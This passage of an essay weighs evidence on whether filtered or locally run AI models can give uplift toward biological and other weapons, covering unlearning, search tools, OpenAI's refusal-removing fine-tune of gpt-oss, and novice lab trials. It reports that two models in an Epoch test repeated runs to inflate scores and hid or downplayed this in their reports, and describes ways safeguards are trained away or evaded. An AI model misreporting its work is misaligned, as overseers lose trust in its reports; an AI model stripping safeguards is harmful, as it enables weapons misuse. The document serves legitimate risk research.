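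This is only partly a case of going beyond the training data, since the French words were there. GPT-2 had to work out how they fitted together. A developer who had correctly described the training data as English pages would still have been wrong to conclude that the model knew no French.

### Three physicists and the open literature

Before language models existed, people had already tested how far public science leads without secret documents. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment in which physicists who had just finished their doctorates tried to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from unclassified sources alone. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment because it aimed to learn what the next country to seek nuclear weapons could do.

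The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified US records, has collected what is public about it. Three physicists took part over three years, although the laboratory had planned for one year. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but had to communicate with their oversight committee in writing so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They finished their design in 1966, and an internal State Department notice later described it as "workable".

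The laboratory made premise 1 of the reassurance true, or nearly so, and tested whether the conclusion followed. The premise may not have held completely, because the physicists reported coming across possible leaks of secret information, both at the laboratory and in published sources. By the official account, the conclusion did not follow, because people who had never seen the instructions worked out a design from published science.

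The physicists thought they had two advantages over the scientists of the Second World War. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read the large technical literature published since 1945. A language model trained on scientific text has both advantages.

But there is little public evidence that the design would have worked. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that censors removed nearly everything in the report that bears on this question. What remains of the laboratory's own critique suggests that the physicists were too confident. The main evidence that the design would have worked is one participant's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein calls it unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as proof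 that such weapons are easy to design.

The records released since he wrote give only a partial answer. They show that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told officials in briefings that the experiment had been a success. The government still withholds the conclusions about whether the design was practical, so outsiders don't know why Frank judged it a success.

Even if the design was sound, people often conclude too much from the experiment. Nobody built anything, and the National Security Archive notes that access to nuclear material is still the most significant barrier. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment is evidence about what capable experts can do with three years and a good library, but not about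 novices or about chemical and biological weapons.

For premise 2, the comparison suggests that the absence of instructions protects people much more from weak reasoners than from strong ones. A model that reasons like a struggling student would get little from the open literature on any hard technical problem, but one that could work as well as a good physicist for months might get as far as these three did.

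### What reasoning can settle and what takes an experiment

One of Wellerstein's doubts is about knowledge that reasoning alone cannot supply. He attributes American and Soviet confidence in their weapons to thousands of test explosions, which both countries used to correct their calculations. The physicists at Livermore had no tests of their own, so they could not know how far off their calculations were.

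Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a proof needs no measurements. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, ten by ten with unit spacing, has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew that other arrangements have more, but he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

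That was a discovery, because the model can't have recalled an answer that nobody had. So language models can invent new things, at least where thought alone is enough. A model can also use reasoning alone to check a calculation, notice that two published results conflict, or choose among known methods. But it can't use reasoning alone to find the value of something nobody has measured, or to be sure that an untried procedure will work. Similarly, a baker can reason that a biscuit with less butter will be drier, but has to bake one to know whether it will still taste good.

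Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test of discovery where experiments are necessary. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The yardstick was a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published it recently enough that neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for experiments, and no access to the internet. Epoch measured

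share of the gain recovered = (score of the model's method − baseline) / (score of the human method − baseline)

where the baseline was a strong existing method.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% of the gain. Its method made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

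Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers could catch this because they knew how to check the work. Someone without that expertise would have had a report that presented the method as effective when it did little.

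Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also did not fully match the results of the human method, though they had probably read about it in training. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks.

This is the best recent evidence for premise 2. The models had a well-defined goal and experiments they could run without human help, and they still didn't find what people had found. But this was a test of one method with two models, and Epoch had chosen a result at the edge of current research. A person who asks for help with something others did decades ago is asking for much less. The models also started without knowing what kind of solution existed, whereas a weapon's existence is a hint, as it was for the physicists at Livermore.

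The evidence may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Better reasoning won't remove the need for experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists collecting data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that might remain even if AI systems gain the creativity and judgement they now lack. This limits what a model can discover, but the limit is narrower than the one in premise 2, because a model can reason from the many experimental results scientists have already published. The ABC-Bench results are consistent with this, since models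 did best on tasks with published methods and worst on the one without.

A more defensible version of premise 2 is therefore that a model can only guess at a fact that depends on an unpublished measurement. This limit may protect people well in subjects where procedures depend on details that only their inventors measured, but it offers almost no protection where scientists have published the details for peaceful reasons.

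### Two opposite effects of growth

Premise 5, that the reassurance stays true as models improve, depends on two opposing trends. As models grow, filtered ones fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject, which favors filtering. But larger and newer models also reason better, so they can infer more from the science that the filter left in.

The gap in the first trend can widen even while the filtered model improves, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the filtered model is safer. An attacker who has just the filtered model cares only whether it contains enough knowledge to be useful.

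In the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but the filtered models still got about 36% of the benefit of being larger on a subject left out of their training data. The uncertainty range for that figure is 13% to 60%.

At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that knowledge of other proteins helps more with some kinds of prediction than others. This makes sense if stability depends largely on physical principles that all proteins share, which a model can learn from non-viral proteins. More generally, filtering out a subject doesn't remove principles that a model can learn from other subjects.

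Protein models can't reason in words, so the result isn't evidence about the second trend. The evidence for that trend comes from unfiltered models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts, and Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4 at combining known ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the developers also changed the training data and methods. This hardly matters for a forecast, since future open models will benefit from better methods as well as larger size.

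A developer can counter better reasoning by filtering more broadly. If a model has to combine several facts to reach a dangerous conclusion, removing any one that it can't replace prevents it from reaching that conclusion. This fits Casper and colleagues' observation that removing a whole field lasts better than removing a niche topic, because a broad filter also removes related facts from which a model might work out the missing ones. But as models reason better, developers have to remove more of this related material, which makes the models less useful to scientists in that field.

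Nobody appears to have published a test of both trends together on a filtered model of frontier scale. The language models in the filtering studies had at most 6.9 billion parameters, too small to reason like the models that proved new theorems. The models that reason best have no published version that differs only in its filtering. Without one, a tester can measure a model's knowledge but can't separate the effect of the filter from the effects of the rest of its training.

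Such a test would need two large models with the same training in extended reasoning, identical except that one subject was filtered out of one model's training data. The tester would give both models problems from that subject and see whether the filtered model caught up as it got more time to reason. Medicine would serve as a harmless stand-in, as it did for Rathi and Radford. The main obstacle is the cost of the second model, which only a few companies could afford at frontier scale.

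## Giving a model the knowledge it lacks

A user can supply facts that a model never learned and can't work out by giving it a document or a search tool. Premise 3, that a locally run model has nothing to draw on beyond its training, is then false. Developers of open-weight models expect users to provide such sources. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models to search the web and open pages so that they could "fetch info beyond their knowledge cutoff", according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

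These models need this help because they recall facts poorly. On about four thousand short factual questions, without browsing, the larger model answered 16.8% correctly and the smaller one 6.7%. Both gave wrong answers to most of the rest. A small model's limited capacity to store facts matters less when it can look them up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, tools raised the smaller model's score from 10.9% to 17.3%, while the larger model, with more than five times as many parameters, scored 14.9% without tools.

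### Why removing a concept does not keep it out

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that a user puts in the prompt. In their example, a model knows a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger as a cat that is big and striped. The developer doesn't want the model to reason about tigers, and removes the concept completely. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras, which it knows as big, striped things that gallop.

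Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". In simplified form, they claim that

original model (question) ≈ unlearned model (missing knowledge + question)

A model trained on filtered data can still follow the missing material if someone supplies it, just as a model that has never seen the word "tiger" can follow a definition of it. The same is true after unlearning, which could at most make a model behave as if it had never seen the material.

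The tiger example makes restoring knowledge look easier than it often is. A one-line definition is enough there because the model already has all the concepts it uses. A definition of a technical procedure leaves out many details, which the user has to supply or the model has to work out. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they accept that models can't do every task from a description alone.

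They conclude that developers also need filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but someone who runs an open-weight model can switch such filters off. They also discuss teaching the model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits, but expect this to fail when a user splits a request into harmless-looking parts. With open weights, the user can also train the prohibition away.

### An open-book biology test

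EleutherAI tested whether its filtered models could use biology they had never learned. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the worrying papers collected for WMDP. It told Claude to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions both with the abstract (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

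The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version. They were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so a model does not need to be very capable to use a short text in this way.

Circuit breaking helped filtered models resist answering correctly even when the abstract gave the answer, which filtering alone could not do. This is apparently because circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing when the model reads harmful text as well as when it writes it. However, no defence held when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied what the filter had removed.

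Legitimate users can benefit from the same weakness. EleutherAI suggests that a company with a closed, filtered model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. A laboratory could similarly give its own papers to a filtered open model. Filtering may therefore hinder scientists less than one would expect from a closed-book test.

The open-book questions mostly tested reading comprehension, since each abstract contained the answer. Using a long, unfamiliar document to carry out a complicated task is much harder.

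### How well models use long documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder skill on harmless material. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of documents containing knowledge unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depended on the documents. Preparing each set and its tasks took about 20 hours.

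*ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the documents and 23.7% of all the tasks with them. The latter was the best result among ten leading models, which averaged 17.2%. Models often failed because they ignored information in the documents. They did worst on tasks that required them to discover a pattern in experimental data or work within a simulated environment, solving 11.8%.

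These results support a weaker version of premise 3, that a model can draw on other sources but often uses them badly. The low scores come partly from strict marking. Tasks averaged about 17 criteria, and a model got credit for a task only if it met all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a 17-criterion task only 24% of the time. Strict marking makes some sense for a technical procedure, where one wrong step can spoil the result. But not every criterion is an essential step, and a real user can point out a mistake and ask again.

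Small open models did much worse. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports scores of 9.1% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 3.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion. Further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning raised the scores to 12.9% and 7.6%. A model that fits easily on a laptop may therefore answer a question about an abstract but fail to apply a long manual. The scores for the leading models date from February 2026, and newer models probably do better.

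### Whether the model adds anything to the document

In response to its own open-book result, EleutherAI argues that a model that can find a dangerous document with a search tool is likely to offer limited uplift, because the person using the model could search for the document directly. LeCun made a similar point when he said that people can get the information from Google.

This is right in the simplest case, where the bakery's biscuit recipe is on a forum in plain English and anyone who finds the page can bake from it. It is less convincing if the recipe is in a professional baker's shorthand, or if six people have posted different versions and only two work. A person could have every page and still need help understanding, choosing between and combining them.

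Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much such help improves people's performance. People with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could use leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four, and raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. This suggests that the models gave people considerably more help than a search engine could.

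One result supports EleutherAI's reply. For a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main published paper on the method. People with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it. But they did not give the paper to the models, some models refused to help, and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model has the right document in its prompt.

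Asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. The researchers' analysis of the written answers suggests that correcting major errors may have mattered more. A search engine can find a paper, but it can't explain a paragraph the reader has misunderstood or notice the reader's mistakes.

Models can also combine sources, as GPT-5.5 did for its stem-cell procedures. A beginner reading the same papers one at a time could easily miss where they differ, but would probably also miss where the model misread them.

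The experiment by Zhang and colleagues can't show how much of the benefit came from what the models already knew and how much from what they looked up. A filtered model would have only what it looked up, so it would probably help less. The sample was also small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

EleutherAI's reply is strongest when there is one clear document that the user can understand, and weakest when the useful material is scattered across a technical literature. Filtering helps most in that second case, where the material is public but takes expertise to gather. However, a capable model with a search tool can do some of that gathering.

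### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker can both retrain an open model and give it a search tool. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, which is little help in predicting what an attacker could make the model do. OpenAI's researchers instead tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

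The researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. They then gave it four of OpenAI's tests and four of SecureBio's. They compared it mainly with o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On average across SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Although the researchers had trained it specifically to find faults in laboratory protocols, it still did worse at this than human experts. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially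 advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. This counts heavily against premise 3, since much of the gain came from the model's ability to look things up. Browsing helps only when missing information is holding the model back. It did little for cybersecurity, where the altered model did not use the browser in 74% of attempts and most failures came from poor planning or trouble with tools.

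The study also tested the effect of reducing the biology in gpt-oss's training data. OpenAI had filtered out some weapons-related material and had also roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once both had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no visible effect.

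This is not strong evidence against filtering. If many documents contain a fact, a model can still learn it from half of them, whereas a good filter tries to remove nearly all of them. Wallace and colleagues also did not train the model on the documents that the weapons filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. Such retraining can take little data, although Glarou and Jaggi found a way to make it take much more.

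### METR's review of the method

The evaluation group METR was one of the study's outside reviewers. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked for one substantive change, the removal of a reference to an earlier draft. METR (2025) says its conclusions stayed the same.

OpenAI limited METR's review to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether to release the model. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

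OpenAI corrected a test of protocol errors that had overstated what models could do, and reran it on every model. It also reported how the model did after training that only removed its refusals. Without that second result, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it had declined to answer.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the altered model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but they can't check whether o3 was below the thresholds.

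The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then download a model more capable than the one OpenAI tested.

### Open models since August 2025

OpenAI's comparison with other open models began to go out of date during testing, when two Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology tests. It had not retrained either model or given them a browser, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single one is a clear leap forward.

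By July 2026, Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) listed both gpt-oss models as archived on its benchmark and GLM-5.2 as newly added. Open models have also overtaken many of the closed models of 2025 in biology. The closed models that Zhang and colleagues tested without human help averaged 41.1% on SecureBio's pathogen test. The weakest open model in Reflection's later comparison scored about seven percentage points higher. Different organisations ran the tests, but the gap suggests today's open models could help beginners with such tasks at least as much as the closed models did in the experiment.

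Open models can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, which can give them abilities that their original training data did not. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents are lowering the skill a person needs to adapt a model.

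## From correct text to a working weapon

Suppose a local model produces entirely correct instructions, whether from memory, by reasoning or with a search tool. A defender of the reassurance can still argue that an untrained person would fail to follow them. This argument no longer claims that the model can't give working guidance, only that such guidance isn't enough. Showing that a model has the knowledge doesn't refute this argument, because it depends on what people can do in a laboratory or workshop.

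### Skill that instructions leave out

Weapons work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words. A bread recipe, for example, may say to knead the dough until it is smooth. An experienced baker can feel when to stop, but would struggle to explain that to someone who had never handled dough. Two studies of past weapons programmes are the usual evidence for how much tacit knowledge matters in weapons work.

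*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws partly on interviews with American designers. The designers relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing, because theory and computer programs could not settle every question. The paper also reports that Soviet scientists took four years after the war to test a copy of an American bomb, although Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of it. Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb, compared with about three for the wartime American project, although some British scientists had worked on that project. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the world might partly "uninvent" them, even if the documents survived.

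The interviews support the argument better than the delays do, because both countries also needed years to produce the nuclear material.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, made a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that expertise in the Soviet bioweapons programme belonged to teams more than to individuals or documents. Staff at a new site could need years to make a transferred process work, even with written protocols and help from experienced colleagues. Secrecy made this worse by stopping people from discussing problems with each other.

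Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known non-government group to have tried to make biological and chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but these did not make up for what its scientists didn't know how to do. Its repeated attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did make a chemical weapon, which it used in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway that killed more than a dozen people and injured many others, though such an attack could have killed far more.

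None of these people had a language model to help them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Aum's chief biologist might have succeeded if an AI assistant had given him tailored instructions and helped him troubleshoot. The Soviet program also had to meet a higher standard than a terrorist would, since a government wants a reliable weapon that it can mass-produce.

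### How much of the skill can be put into words

Researchers divide tacit knowledge into types, and a model could help with some much more than others. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that people could write down but usually don't, such as a small change that makes a published protocol work. Communal knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* predicts that models will do little for physical skill but will make the other two types easier to acquire, since a model can put an unwritten tip into words and draw on many fields at once.

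In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues at SecureBio prefer to sort skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms as evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills. However, most of those students had teachers to help them, which someone working in secret would lack.

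In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the RAND Corporation, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They break technical projects down into elements that a model can describe in words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build an explosive. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024, and report that all three, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

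This is direct evidence against premise 4, which says that a local model cannot give working guidance. But Brent and McKelvey judged the guidance only by reading it. Nobody followed it in a laboratory, and they had no comparison group of people using only the internet. Experts also know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. The Norwegian's case shows that a determined individual can succeed, and Aum's shows that a well-funded group can fail, but neither shows how often such attempts succeed or fail. To find out, researchers have to give many people the same task and compare how they do with and without a model.

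### Tests of planning

The first such exercise to get wide attention took place in an MIT classroom in 2023. Within an hour, students with no scientific training had used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens and ways of acquiring them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

RAND then ran a controlled test, probably the one LeCun cited. It asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack and randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated the plans, and the difference between the two groups' ratings was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64). RAND concluded in 2024 that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. But with so few teams, the test could have missed a small or moderate effect, and the models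 it used dated from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. With the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A more recent trial, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered all four weapon types. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a little relevant education, which for chemistry meant at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field. One group planned an attack with a model from the start, and another used only the internet. A third planned with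 the internet on the first day and revised its plan with a model on the second. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan scored its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

Some of the plans written with a model were rated as highly as an expert's instructions. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over using the internet alone only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore write at an expert's level without improving the finished plan much. Because the results varied by weapon type, findings in biology may not apply to the other three types.

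In the trial, the people who revised their plans with a model also had an extra day to work on them. No group spent a second day revising with only the internet, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time.

### Novices at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues covered more than planning. It had 57 beginners work on difficult biology problems. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked under only one of these conditions, usually on a single long task.

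On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On the pathogen test, beginners scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for beginners with models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison between beginners and experts is less reliable than the one between the two groups of beginners.

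The overall improvement that Zhang and colleagues found was much larger than in the planning studies of 2024.

The beginners often did worse than the models would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model by itself scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the people using models. The same models could help people more if people learned to rely on them more when the models are right. Greater reliance would also do more damage when a model was wrong, and such errors matter more in a laboratory than on a test.

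### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of practical work took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Active Site, reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience who worked there for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

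The five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out the method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from checked whether it met the standard.

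The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. 68.8% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of those without, which just missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average.

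Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a substantial benefit. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

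The trial therefore can't show that models were useless in the laboratory, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. It is also mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic skills fairly quickly. But nearly everyone failed to complete the whole sequence, even though they were given a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which removed much of the difficulty.

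### Why the laboratory results were worse

Physical skill is part of the explanation. A written description can't fully convey how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because they could watch someone do the work. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, which could have shown the models what they were doing.

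The questions also differed. In the computer study, experts had written a precise question with the relevant facts in it. A person in the laboratory had to notice a problem, work out what mattered and describe it. An expert can do this and spot a bad answer, but a beginner may be unable to do either. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), using participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. Choosing the pieces is purely computational and needs no manual skill.

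The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to produce the right result, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle:

12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Others chose an unsuitable method for joining them. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been much higher:

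12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The second figure could be too generous, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, 31 of the 60 people who got far enough to request materials made a mistake before manual skill could affect the outcome. Researchers who count only the finished products can mistake a model's errors for a lack of tacit knowledge.

This matters a great deal for premise 5, the forecast that the reassurance will stay true. Better models won't improve anyone's manual skill, but they can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Until someone runs such a trial, there is stronger evidence that the advice has improved than that beginners achieve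 more with it.

METR (2026) adds that trials like this measure both what a model can do and how well people use it. Eight weeks may be too short for people to learn to use a model well or to build helpful tools around it. Four leading models came out during the trial, so it was testing an earlier generation almost from the start.

### Doing the work with machines

Machines could also do some of the manual work for a user. Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese system that turns requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments, so the person asking doesn't need the skill to carry them out. People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and help when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved no cells or animals and did not test whether a beginner could do anything dangerous with the system.

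Commercial laboratories that take orders over the internet face similar limits. In the spring 2026 *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in one such laboratory. However, experts told her that these laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does. She calls the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out a significant constraint, but says it could shrink within two to five years. That would weaken the fallback even if people's own skills never improved.

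Li and colleagues argue that automation and outsourcing may make materials and equipment, which some critics consider the true bottleneck, easier to obtain. They add that some kinds of knowledge help a person get round obstacles to obtaining them, so knowledge and materials are not completely separate barriers.

### Who gains the most

Most of these trials recruited beginners, because companies worry that models will give dangerous abilities to people who lack them. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with some university training may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist from a neighbouring field could use a model to fill in what they don't know, while an expert mainly gains speed. A government programme may gain relatively little because it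 already employs experts, although a small improvement to a large programme can still matter.

In OpenAI's early test, the biologists improved more than the students, which weakly fits this pattern. If the pattern is real, the laboratory trial tested the people least able to use correct text. The beginners' failure would then be little evidence of how a trained scientist with bad intentions would do, because that scientist already has much of the tacit knowledge the fallback depends on.

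### Open and closed models in the studies

Nearly all this evidence comes from closed models. The table lists the main studies. All except Brent and McKelvey's compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

| Study | People and task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams planning an attack | Models of summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students answering questions | GPT-4, closed | Small improvement, not significant |
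| Brent and McKelvey | Conversations with models, no trial | One open, two closed | Accurate guidance, in the researchers' judgement |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners working at computers | Mainly leading closed models | Odds of a correct answer about four times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners in a laboratory | Leading closed models | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
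| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited training planning attacks | Pre-release testing by Amazon | Material improvement for radiological weapons only |

The results are still useful for judging today's leading open models, which have caught up in biology with the closed models of mid-2025. The models in the laboratory trial also ran without their usual filters, as an open model on a private computer would. But the results are a poor guide to what a small model on a laptop can do, particularly on long tasks.

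### Marginal risk

Even a model that helps someone build a weapon may carry little marginal risk if other resources would have helped just as much, because the calculation subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway:

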